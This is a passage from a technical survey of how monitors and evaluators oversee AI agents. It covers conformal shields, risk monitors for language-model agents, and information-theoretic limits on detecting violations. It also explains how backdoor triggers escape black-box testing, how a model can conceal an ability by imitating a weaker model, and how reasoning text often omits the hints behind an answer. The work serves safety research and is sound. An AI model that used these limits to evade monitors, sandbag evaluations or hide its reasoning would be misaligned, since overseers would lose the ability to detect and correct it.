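For a car that steers by camera, nobody can write down the probability of every image in every state. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, instead train neural networks to predict, from the most recent images, the probability that the car will stay on the track for the next k frames. One design predicts this probability directly. Another forecasts the coming images, or a compressed version of them, and a second network then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. In tests on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical racing cars, the forecasting design did better over long horizons.

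Conformal prediction then calibrates the output, as the threshold rule for proceeding requires. Like marginal coverage, this calibration holds only on average, over cases that resemble the calibration data. Long forecasts are less likely to meet that condition, because small errors accumulate until the forecast images no longer look like the training images. Mao and colleagues therefore adjust the safety network to the new images while the system runs, which substantially reduced false positives in their tests. The adjustment uses no information about whether the car stayed safe, so it cannot show that the probabilities are still calibrated.

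Conformal prediction can also produce a set of possible states instead of a probability. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use such sets to decide which actions an agent may take. They first assume that the agent sees its state perfectly. For each state s and action a, they compute σ(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps if the agent takes a. They permit the action in s if σ(s, a) ≤ λ. They then adjust the perception network so that it returns a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The agent may take an action only if it is permitted in every state in the set.

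The theorem states that a permitted action satisfies σ(s, a) ≤ λ with probability at least 1 − α. This covers one action and assumes that the agent sees perfectly and acts as safely as possible from then on. The probability is also an average over all observations. Strictly, α bounds the joint probability that the agent receives permission and is in a state where the action is too dangerous. The error rate among permitted actions alone can be higher than α.

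Scarbro and colleagues prove that, with perfect perception, the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ, if the agent never runs out of permitted actions. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, the bound is 95.8%, which is too high to be useful. They give no bound for a whole run with imperfect perception.

In the paper's case study, a simulated robot stood in for a plane on a taxiway, with 15 possible combinations of position and heading. Demanding higher coverage made the agent less likely to leave the taxiway. It also made the sets of states larger, so there was more often no action that was safe in every state in the set. The paper does not settle what should happen then, but mentions stopping or alerting a human operator.

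Coverage can mislead when the unsafe state is rare. In the running example, a procedure that ignores the monitor and always returns the set {compliant} has 99% coverage, because 99% of runs are compliant. Returning {compliant} when the monitor is silent and both modes when it raises a flag gives 99.8%. If the overseer requires 99.9%, the set must contain both modes in every run, so an agent that may act only when the set is {compliant} can never act.

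### Scores for language-model agents

Four papers from 2026 apply running estimates of risk to language models. Three of them compute a score without bounding its errors. The fourth, DreamGuard, computes a score and bounds its false-alarm rate.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) addresses sequences of actions that look harmless one at a time but can together cause a violation. For example, an agent may read customer records, save them to a working file and email the team a summary that still contains the raw customer data. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels. The highest level, "Violated", requires sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action. It is an absorbing state of a Markov chain, meaning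 that an agent that reaches it stays there.

The probabilities of moving between levels come from 285 training runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

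Raising this matrix to the power h gives the probability of a violation within h steps. Within five steps, it is 46.3% from "mild" and 29.5% from "critical". The probability is higher from "mild" because the matrix mixes different kinds of task, and "mild" states occur mostly in the kinds where violations are common. The monitor therefore uses a separate matrix for each of four kinds of task, and raises a flag when the probability exceeds a threshold. The chain also implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, because it has no state for finishing the task.

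On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each action separately caught 20 of the violations and flagged 13 of the safe runs. The comparison gives the monitor an advantage because the labels come from the same rules it uses. Under those rules, sending an email after reading sensitive data is a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first.

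Task type may also explain most of the result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 system-administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task without reading the run would catch 96.8% of violations in the full data and flag 11.7% of safe runs. In testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and flagged 11.8% of safe runs, so there is little evidence that tracking the agent's steps improved detection.

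SafetyDrift works from what the agent has visibly done. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, look for a hidden disposition to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a stand-in for the task instead of doing it. They fine-tuned models on different proportions of reward-hacking examples and trained a classifier to recognise the resulting activations. At each step, their monitor combines the classifier's score with the model's uncertainty about its next word and with facts about the situation, such as whether a shortcut is available. A logistic regression turns these inputs into a risk estimate for the next action, without carrying forward a belief about the hidden disposition from earlier steps.

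The main test used household tasks in a text-based world, with added shortcuts such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A Qwen model trained on a 50% mixture took shortcuts in 45% of steps, with an average activation score of 0.894. The version trained only on reward hacking had a higher score, 0.966, but took shortcuts in only 1.9% of steps. The activation score was therefore a poor guide to how often a model took shortcuts.

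Adding uncertainty and context to the activations helped the monitor predict bad actions in general, which covered 53% of steps. Average precision was 0.164 above the base rate, the score expected from random guessing, when the monitor used all inputs, and 0.020 above it when the monitor used activations alone. The benefit was less clear for shortcuts. The fifth of steps with the highest estimated risk contained 67.9% of shortcuts when the monitor used activations alone and 60.3% when it used all inputs. The tests measure how well the monitor ranks steps, not whether its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, although the paper calls it "context-calibrated".

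To build up evidence over time, Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, puts a language model inside a Bayesian filter. The language model reads the latest evidence and returns a probability q(s) for each hidden state. The filter then combines q with its forecast f(s), the sum in the Bayes update:

b′(s) ∝ q(s)^η × f(s)

The exponent η, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the language model's answer receives. At 0 the filter ignores it.

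The formula puts q where Bayes' rule has O(o | s), the probability of the evidence given the state. A language model asked how probable each state is will give a different quantity, which may already take the prior into account. In the running example, a perfectly calibrated language model would answer 13.9% after a flag. If the filter combined this with its own 1% prior at η = 1, it would count the rarity of violations twice and return 0.16%. If the language model instead treated both modes as equally likely before seeing the flag, it would answer 94.1%, and the filter would correctly return 13.9%.

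Dixon tested the filter on stock-market conditions from 2021 to 2025, not on an AI agent, using four hidden states that ranged from "risk-on" to "crisis". The paper's risk measure multiplies the uncertainty of the belief, one plus a measure of how far the belief has just moved, and the average loss on the worst days. It peaked between March and June 2025, during disputes over tariffs and the escalation between Israel and Iran. As a safety measure for an overseer, it would have a serious flaw, because uncertainty is zero when the belief is certain, and the measure would therefore be zero even if the overseer were certain that the system was violating.

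### A bound on false alarms

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written states with a learned one. Its monitor receives the task instruction, the history of the run and the agent's proposed action. A recurrent neural network compresses the history into a fixed-size state and predicts how that state would change if the action went ahead. The monitor uses this prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the run. It smooths the second score over time and combines the two so that a high value in either raises the combined score. It blocks the action if the immediate score is too high, and puts it on hold if the combined score is too high.

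The scores are not probabilities of a violation. In training, the target for the build-up score was 1 at a hazardous step and decreased exponentially going back through the earlier steps, at a rate the designers chose.

The guarantee comes from how Lin and colleagues set the monitor's thresholds. For the hold threshold, they take a set of safe runs, record the highest combined score in each, and sort these maxima. With 99 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. If a new safe run is exchangeable with those 99, its maximum has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. They set the block threshold the same way, with a stricter limit.

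This calculation doesn't use unsafe runs, so it doesn't limit how many violations the monitor misses. A monitor that flagged 5% of all runs at random would meet the same guarantee but miss 95% of violations.

On held-out SafetyDrift runs, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones, taking about 27 milliseconds per call. Every detection and false-alarm rate in the paper's main comparison on this benchmark is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests the test had only 27 runs of each kind. With one miss in 27, we would have 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 16%. DreamGuard also reads the task instruction, so it could exploit the link between task type and label.

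Lin and colleagues applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks, where the guarantee does not hold because the calibration runs came from SafetyDrift. On AgentDojo, which tests agents against hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and flagged 29.4% of safe ones. With the running example's 1% prior, a flag would raise the probability of a violation to 20.8% at SafetyDrift's error rates, but to only 2.6% at AgentDojo's.

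## How the observations limit what any monitor can achieve

DreamGuard's guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. Keeping both error rates low is harder, and how well any monitor can do it depends on how different safe and unsafe systems look in its observations.

### A floor under the two error rates

Let P_c(o) be the probability of observation o when the agent is compliant, and P_v(o) its probability when the agent is violating. An event A is any set of observations, such as all transcripts in which the agent deletes a log. The total-variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to one event:

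δ = max over A of |P_v(A) − P_c(A)| = ½ Σₒ |P_v(o) − P_c(o)|

The event that collects every observation more probable under P_v gives the largest difference. Since both distributions sum to 1, P_v exceeds P_c there by exactly as much as it falls short elsewhere, which explains the factor of ½. The distance is 0 when both states produce every observation equally often, and 1 when no observation can come from both. (It has nothing to do with the δ in the earlier statements about confidence.)

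A monitor that uses no random numbers amounts to a set A of observations that it flags. Its miss rate is 1 − P_v(A) and its false-alarm rate is P_c(A), so

miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − (P_v(A) − P_c(A)) ≥ 1 − δ

A monitor that uses random numbers switches between such sets. Its error sum is an average of sums that are all at least 1 − δ, so the bound holds for it too. *Hypothesis testing and Le Cam's method* (Kandasamy, Bai and Fu, 2023) proves that flagging an observation whenever it is more probable in the violating state than in the compliant one always achieves an error sum of exactly 1 − δ.

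The proof holds regardless of the monitor's intelligence or computing power. A more capable monitor can get closer to the floor, but only different observations can lower the floor. A monitor with limited computing time may not get close to it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on a language model's prompts and outputs also face computational barriers.

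In the running example, suppose the overseer sees only whether the monitor raised a flag. A flag has probability 0.80 in a violating run and 0.05 in a compliant one, so silence has probability 0.20 and 0.95 respectively. Both pairs differ by 0.75, so δ = 0.75 and the floor is 0.25. If the overseer stops every flagged run, it misses 20% of violating runs and stops 5% of compliant ones. These error rates add up to 0.25, so no rule based only on the flag can have a lower sum.

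The full transcript's δ is at least as large as the flag's, because reducing a transcript to one flag can lose evidence but not add any. Tests of a monitor therefore give only a lower bound on δ. If a monitor has error rates of 0.20 and 0.05, the material it read has a δ of at least 0.75. A poor result does not prove that δ is small, because another monitor might do better on the same material.

The sum also doesn't show how sharply one error rate rises as the other falls. Suppose the overseer in the example wants a miss rate of 1%. The floor would allow a false-alarm rate as low as 24%. But an overseer that sees only the flag would have to stop every flagged run and a random 95% of the unflagged ones, which gives a false-alarm rate of 95.25%.

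*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes the full trade-off between misses and false alarms for AI agents that use tools. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, and no rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can go below it. Richer information can lower these limits but never raises them. The result assumes that blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next. If a blocked agent tries again in another way, the probabilities that determine the limits change, and data collected without blocking may not reveal the new ones.

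### Several readings

If the monitor reads a run twice and its errors are independent given the mode, the possible results are these:

| Flags in two readings | Probability if violating | Probability if compliant | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0400 | 0.9025 | 0.0400 |
| One | 0.3200 | 0.0950 | 0.0950 |
| Two | 0.6400 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.1375 |

The best rule assigns each result to the state in which it is more probable, so it errs with the smaller of the two probabilities. The last column therefore adds up to the new floor, 0.1375, and δ rises to 0.8625. The overseer reaches this floor by stopping a run if either reading produces a flag. This lowers the miss rate to 0.04 and raises the false-alarm rate to 0.0975. In 10,000 runs, 4 violating runs would go ahead instead of 20, but the overseer would stop about 965 compliant runs instead of 495.

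Five independent readings would lower the floor to 2.9%, and ten would lower it to 0.19%. Kandasamy and colleagues show that the floor cannot fall faster than exponentially unless some observation is impossible in one of the states. Their proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probabilities in the two states. The divergence of n independent readings is n times that of one.

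Independence matters more here than the number of readings. If the second reading always repeats the first, δ stays at 0.75. Suppose instead that in one violating run in ten, the observations follow P_c, the same distribution as in a compliant run. Those runs cannot be distinguished from compliant ones, so δ cannot exceed 0.9 and the floor cannot fall below 10%, however many readings the overseer takes. An overseer that assumed ten independent readings would calculate a floor of 0.19%.

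Evaluators face a similar limit when they test a model before release. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that differs from a safe one only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test inputs. For one randomly chosen test, δ is then at most ε. With m independent tests, the chance that none uses a trigger input is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case both models give the same results. The floor is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵐ.

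If triggers appear in 0.1% of test inputs, the floor after 100 tests is 90.5%, so the evaluator can do little better than guess which model they have. The evaluator needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger, as in the earlier calculation for a failure rate of 0.1%. If users meet the trigger much more often than testers do, a clean test result is weak evidence about the risk in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow and then sold to someone who lives in a snowy region.

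### A gate that admits actions

Some safety systems use a gate instead of a flag. The AI system proposes an action, and the gate allows it only if it belongs to a set the gate has certified. Otherwise control passes to a fallback, a separately verified safe mode. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the limit for every such gate.

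Take two hidden states, x and x′, and an action a that is safe in x but not in x′. For example, an agent wants to email a summary to a client. In x the summary comes from a public brochure, and in x′ it contains another customer's data. The theorem connects three quantities:

- The risk ᾱ is an upper limit on the probability, in x′, that the gate certifies a set with at least one unsafe action in it.
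- The lost usefulness β is an upper limit on the probability, in x, that the gate leaves out the safe action a.
- The distance δ is the total-variation distance between everything the gate can base its decision on in x and in x′.

The theorem states that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof has three steps.

1. In x′, the action a is unsafe. Whenever the gate certifies a there, its set contains an unsafe action, so the probability that it certifies a in x′ is at most ᾱ.
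2. Whether the gate certifies a depends only on its observations and its own random numbers. The probability of this event can differ between x and x′ by at most δ, so in x it is at most ᾱ + δ.
3. By the definition of β, the gate certifies a in x with probability at least 1 − β. Hence 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ, and rearranging gives the result.

In the running example, the action is "continue". The risk is 0.20, the lost usefulness is 0.05 and the distance δ is 0.75, which add up to exactly 1. A designer can also use the inequality to work out how large δ must be. A gate that certifies a safe action at least 95% of the time, with a risk of at most 1%, needs a δ of at least 0.94. Even that may not be enough, as the example of the overseer with a 1% target miss rate shows.

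For a gate with many possible actions, ᾱ is stricter than the miss rate for any one of them. It counts every set that contains an unsafe action, whether or not the agent proposes that action. Wan and colleagues define it this way because an agent that knows what the gate will accept could look for the unsafe action.

The theorem applies to each pair of states that need different decisions, so the pair that is hardest to tell apart sets the limit. In the example where one violating run in ten looks exactly like a compliant one, the floor for violating runs as a whole was 10%. If the overseer treats those disguised runs as a separate state, the δ between them and compliant runs is 0, and risk and lost usefulness must add up to at least 100%. A test that averages over all violating runs would not show this higher floor.

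All three quantities are statewise, so they do not depend on the prior. The joint probability can still be low when δ is 0, but only because the prior is low.

### What probing can add

An overseer can also probe the system, for instance by asking it a question or running it on a test case, and choose each probe based on earlier results. Wan and colleagues define δ_T as the largest distance any probing strategy can reach with T observations. The theorem then holds for every strategy, with δ_T in place of δ.

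To show how slowly probing may help, the paper works out a case in which each reading is a linear function of the hidden state plus Gaussian noise. Let s be the largest difference a single probe can produce between the average readings in the two states, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

1. One reading has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most s²/2.
2. Divergences add up over successive readings, even if later probes depend on earlier results. T readings therefore have a divergence of at most Ts²/2.
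3. Pinsker's inequality states that the total-variation distance is at most √(divergence ÷ 2). Hence δ_T ≤ s√T ÷ 2.

Doubling this bound takes four times as many observations. The table shows the bound for s = 0.1 alongside the exact distance when the overseer always uses the best probe, calculated with a formula from Indian Institute of Science (IISc) lecture notes.

| Readings | Upper bound on δ | Exact δ | Floor under the error sum |
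|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 1,083 | none below 1 | 0.90 | 10% |

The square root appears because, when the readings are added up, the difference between the states grows in proportion to T while the noise grows only as √T. The bound is useful when each reading is weak evidence, but with strong evidence it soon exceeds 1 and rules nothing out, as it does for the two-mode monitor.

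Transcripts of language models are not linear functions with Gaussian noise, so these numbers illustrate the effect but do not estimate its size. The last two steps of the argument also hold more generally. If every probe has a divergence of at most k, whatever came before it, then δ_T is at most √(Tk ÷ 2). This limit still applies to an adaptive strategy, even though such a strategy can find the most informative probe sooner.

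If no probe separates the two states, then s = 0 and δ_T = 0 for every T. For example, the altered programs that Sun and colleagues built pass the same tests as the faithful ones, so repeating those tests, however often, would not change the overseer's belief. The overseer would need a different kind of observation, such as a new test of the behaviour that changed.

Srivastava reaches a similar conclusion for evaluators that choose their own test inputs. In his worst case, the triggers are scattered at random, so every new query has the same probability ε of finding one, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier answers. The chance of finding a trigger within m queries is at most mε. Real triggers may follow a pattern that a good evaluator can guess, and then choosing inputs would help more.

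An overseer that can perfectly tell two known states apart may still be unable to certify an action. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the hidden state consists of two numbers, each measured by its own sensor. An action is safe as long as 0.87 times the first number plus 0.50 times the second stays below a limit. The best way to tell apart two given states with different weighted sums is to use only the first sensor, and with enough readings the separation becomes almost perfect. But this leaves the second number completely unknown, so the overseer can never show that the sum is below the limit. The best plan for certifying the action takes about 63% of readings from the first sensor and the rest from the second.

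The same thing can happen in oversight. Staff might train a model to misbehave in one way and show that their monitor perfectly distinguishes it from a compliant model. That result would not apply to a violation that differs from compliance in a way the monitor does not measure.

### What the theorem leaves open

Wan and colleagues stress that a partially observed system can still be operated safely. The theorem rules out a gate that resolves the ambiguity during the run from observations that are insufficient to resolve it. They list three alternatives, which the email example can illustrate.

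- The designers can rule out the unsafe state in advance. If the agent has no access to customer data, its summary cannot contain any, and the gate has no ambiguity to resolve. The assurance then depends on the design argument being true. In the Anthropic exercises, everyone relied on a network isolation that did not exist.
- The gate can certify only actions that are safe in both states. It could let the agent save the summary as a draft inside the company, whatever the summary contains.
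- If no available action is safe in both states, the gate can hand control to the fallback, for instance by pausing the agent until a person has read the summary.

The last two options give up the action a in both states, so β is 1 and the theorem holds regardless of the observations. A gate that must be safe in every state it cannot exclude has only these three options. Under a chance constraint, an overseer can also accept a limited risk and let the action go ahead.

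### Histories that look alike

Control engineers have known the case δ = 0 since Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Their theory covers machines whose behaviour is a sequence of events, only some of which the supervisor can observe. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) calls two histories "lookalike" if they leave the same record of observable events.

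A specification is observable if, whenever two permitted histories look the same to the monitor and the same next event is possible after both, it permits that event after both or after neither. For example, if the log records only "read a file", the monitor can't distinguish reading the brochure from reading the customer file. A rule that permits the email after one but forbids it after the other is therefore not observable.

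A supervisor can enforce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if both observability and controllability hold. Controllability means that the rule never requires the supervisor to prevent an event it has no power over. Wan and colleagues describe their theorem at δ = 0 as the statistical form of the observability condition and do not claim the idea is new. They add error rates and a way to account for partial evidence.

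### What tests can show about a model's abilities

States that look alike also limit what an evaluator can learn about a model's abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes each agent, whether model or evaluator, by how it divides possible inputs into cells, each containing inputs the agent cannot tell apart. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. The main assumption is that an agent's reply depends only on which cell the input is in.

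The theory gives a one-sided bound, based on two facts.

- A model that is at least as sharp as its evaluator can behave as if it were only as sharp. For each input, it can work out which of the evaluator's cells the input is in and reply on that basis, ignoring any finer differences it has noticed.
- A model that cannot tell apart two inputs that the evaluator separates has to give both the same reply. If no reply is acceptable for both, it fails at least one of them.

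Mahran uses these facts to build an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input. If the model can give a reply in each of the evaluator's cells, it can pass on every input exactly when it is at least as sharp as the evaluator. Such a model can also tell inputs apart well enough for any other test the evaluator can grade, provided each input has an acceptable reply. So no other gradable test can certify more about what the model can tell apart.

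In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are 20 solutions to a problem. Each has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge looks only at the final answer, so it divides the solutions into ten cells, each with one valid and one flawed solution. The table shows four models the judge might test.

| Model | What it can tell apart | Echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp but concealing | Reasoning and final answer | Passes all 20 |
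| Equal to the judge | Final answer only | Passes all 20 |
| Weaker | Final answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails |
| Mixed | Reasoning and final answer, but mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails |

The first two models reply to every input with a valid solution that has the correct final answer. Since their replies are identical, the total-variation distance between them is 0, and the miss rate and false-alarm rate of any detector of concealed ability must add up to at least 1. A detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment does even worse, because it misses the concealing model and flags the two honestly weak models. Mahran therefore recommends including honestly weak models in any test of such a detector.

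If a model gives suitable replies to both 3 and 8, it must be able to tell them apart, whatever its motives. If it answers 3 to both, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may have chosen to reply as if it were. The evaluator can infer a lack of ability only by assuming that the model cooperated, so a safety argument that relies on behavioural tests alone to show that a model lacks an ability must make the same assumption. Asking the model does not help, because a test cannot refute a false claim to lack an ability if the model fails it deliberately.

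Passing an echo test also does not show competence, because a model can pass every such test by copying its input without understanding it. Most language models can copy text, so the test would establish little about them in practice. A test that asks for a correct answer can show competence when the model succeeds, but a failure still has the same two explanations.

Adding a second judge can make it possible to certify more, but only if the new judge separates a pair of inputs that no existing judge separates. In the worked example, a judge that looks only at the reasoning would do this, while more samples from the original judge would not. With the new judge added, the concealing model would fail on the flawed solutions if it kept giving the same replies, but so would the model that is honestly unable to read the reasoning, so the judges still could not tell the two apart.

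Observations that the model cannot influence are more useful against concealment. Suppose the evaluator compares the model's reasoning text with a log that the model cannot write to, and rejects any pairing of text and log that no real situation could produce. The model can then use its reasoning text to hide only differences that do not appear in the log either. Readings of the model's activations can add information in the same way, but the model may still treat two internal states differently when a reading gives the same result for both.

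Evaluators can also change the model. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of language models. The noise raised the scores of models instructed to underperform in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This result does not contradict the theory, because a model with altered weights is a different agent and may no longer conceal what the original concealed.

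### How far the assumptions hold

Mahran assumes that a model has no memory of earlier tests and always gives the same reply to the same input. The claim that weaker models must fail depends on both assumptions. Suppose the judge sends 3 and 8 once each, in random order, to a model that cannot tell them apart. If the model has no memory and its replies are fixed, it is certain to fail at least one test. If it still has no memory but chooses its replies at random, Mahran shows that it passes both with probability at most one quarter. With memory, it could answer 3 once and 8 once, and would pass both half the time.

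Repeating the tests reduces these chances. If the judge sends each number five times, a model that replies at random passes all ten tests with a probability of at most 1 in 1,024. A model with memory that can use the fact that each number comes up five times passes with a probability of 1 in 252, because it has to pick which five tests contain the 3. Starting each test in a fresh session removes the memory, unless the model can save notes in files and read them later.

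Memory does not weaken the argument that evaluators cannot rule out concealed ability. A concealing model can ignore its memory just as it can ignore a distinction, and if it reproduces a weaker model's replies exactly, no sequence of tests will separate the two. It is less certain that a real model could do this. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist but not that the model can find them, which would require knowledge of how the weaker model behaves. An imperfect imitation leaves a δ above 0, so repeated tests can build up evidence, but only that the model differs from that particular weaker model. To conclude that it is concealing ability, the evaluator would also need to know how honest models of similar ability behave.

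The theory also treats each distinction as all or nothing, while a real model may confuse 8 with 3 only some of the time. Mahran leaves this case open, but the error-sum bound covers part of it. Let η be the total-variation distance between the model's replies to 3 and its replies to 8. If no reply is acceptable for both, the model's two failure rates must add up to at least 1 − η, because the model, like a monitor, has to tell two states apart. If it passes 90% of the time on each number, η must be at least 0.8. If it passes half the time on each, η could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because a model that separates the two numbers perfectly can fail on purpose.

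Finally, a weaker model is guaranteed to fail only if the evaluator tests every input, or at least both members of a pair that the model confuses. That is feasible with 20 solutions but not with all the prompts a language model might receive. If a model passes on a sample, the evaluator can certify only the distinctions between inputs in that sample, and Mahran does not estimate how many tests it would take to find a pair that the model confuses.

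## How much today's monitors of language models can see

Nobody can calculate δ for a language model's transcripts, because nobody can write down the probability of every transcript. Researchers instead measure how well particular monitors do on particular material, which gives only a lower bound on δ. Xu avoids this problem by building tests in which δ is known.

### Leak tests with a known limit

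In Xu's tests, a language-model service handles requests from several customers. One customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the service states a value. In a leak, the value belongs to another customer. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it. Each of the 40 kinds of detail has a pool of four equally plausible values. The test draws two values from the pool and tosses a coin to decide which one belongs to the customer who asked. Leaked and correct values then have the same distribution, so δ is 0.

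Xu makes a share λ of leaks visible by taking the leaked value from the pool for a different kind of detail, so that the service might give a blood type as a delivery address. δ then equals λ. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean replies approved. Guessing gives 50%, and the bound on the error sum implies that no monitor can exceed ½ + ½δ.

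Xu tested nine language models as monitors, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At δ = 0 they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At δ = 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong kind, a 20-line program scored 100%. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Stronger models did not do noticeably better. However, nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none is among the strongest of 2026.

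Most of the shortfall disappeared when Xu added one instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. The average across the seven models tested with and without it rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At δ = 0 the instruction made no difference, as the bound requires.

Xu divides a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts. Let δ_H be the largest distance between leaks and clean replies that a monitor could exploit with the background knowledge it has. If B is the balanced accuracy, then

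1 − B = (½ − ½δ) + ½(δ − δ_H) + (½ + ½δ_H − B)

The irreducible part, ½ − ½δ, is due to evidence missing from the observations. The knowledge part, ½(δ − δ_H), is due to evidence that the monitor could use only if it knew more. The remainder, the utilisation part, is due to evidence that the monitor could have used but didn't. The tests include an example of each.

| Test | Balanced accuracy | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
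|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked and correct values look alike | about 50% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| Leaks always show one particular value from the right pool | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |
| Leaks show a value of the wrong kind | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39.1 points |

In the middle row, a monitor told which value to look for would make no mistakes, but a monitor cannot infer that value from general knowledge about addresses. Outside such tests, an overseer does not know δ or δ_H, so it cannot calculate the split. It can still try simple changes, such as giving the monitor a clearer instruction. If that raises the score, part of the shortfall was utilisation, and the overseer should fix the monitor before collecting new observations.

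### A second run, imagined or real

When leaked and correct values look alike, the monitor needs a second run of the same request, with different data in the other customer's account, to tell them apart. If the stated value changes, it came from that account. Xu varied what the monitor received and whether it also got an explicit rule for comparing the values.

| What the monitor has | Without the rule | With the rule |
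|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| Two real runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

The monitors that had to imagine the second run did no better than chance. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess from the pool. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu let them answer that they could not verify the reply, they did so in only 12.6% of these undecidable cases.

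The pattern held in transcripts from a real security flaw in serving software, where the monitors scored above 90% with two runs and the rule. It was less reliable for sycophancy, in which a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. With two runs and the rule, monitors averaged 83.9% on sycophancy, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. In long agent sessions, two of seven monitors did well on short transcripts but lost up to 39 points as the transcripts grew. An overseer therefore has to test a monitor on the property and transcript length it will be used for.

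Real services also word their replies differently each time, so a monitor that blocks every difference would block most clean replies. Xu compared a narrow rule, which checks only the requested value, with a broad one, which checks for any difference. The narrow rule caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested value and flagged 0.9% of clean replies, but it caught only 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. The broad rule caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but flagged 75.7% of clean replies.

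A simple model explains why a compromise between the two doesn't help much. Suppose a reply has m parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any one of them, and each part changes harmlessly between runs with probability q. A monitor that compares s of the parts has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (1 + (s/m) × (1 − q)ˢ)

The factor s/m is the chance that the leak is in a compared part, and (1 − q)ˢ is the chance that no compared part changes harmlessly. With 20 parts and q = 10%, comparing one part gives 52%, comparing all 20 gives 56%, and the best choice, nine or ten parts, gives only 59%. If q falls to 1%, comparing all 20 gives 91%. The overseer therefore gains far more by reducing harmless variation than by choosing the right number of parts. One way to reduce it is to compare facts instead of wording.

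Xu also found a flaw in an earlier version of the tests, which used handwritten pairs of values. Two frontier language models had certified that leaks and clean replies were indistinguishable in all 40 cases. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the leaked value was the larger, higher or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by blocking large values. Correcting this overturned three findings. For example, the score of monitors that had the customer's true value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%. An overseer that estimates δ from its own test cases also risks measuring an accidental pattern in how its staff wrote them.

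### What the reasoning text discloses

Many monitors read a model's reasoning text, which helps only if the text mentions what drove the decision. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the models acknowledged using them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) applied the method to 12 open-weight models and checked the reasoning text and the final answer separately. The hints pointed to wrong answers, for example by citing a professor's opinion, a leaked answer key, or the model's own supposed earlier answer. The models gave the hinted answer in 10,506 cases.

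| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

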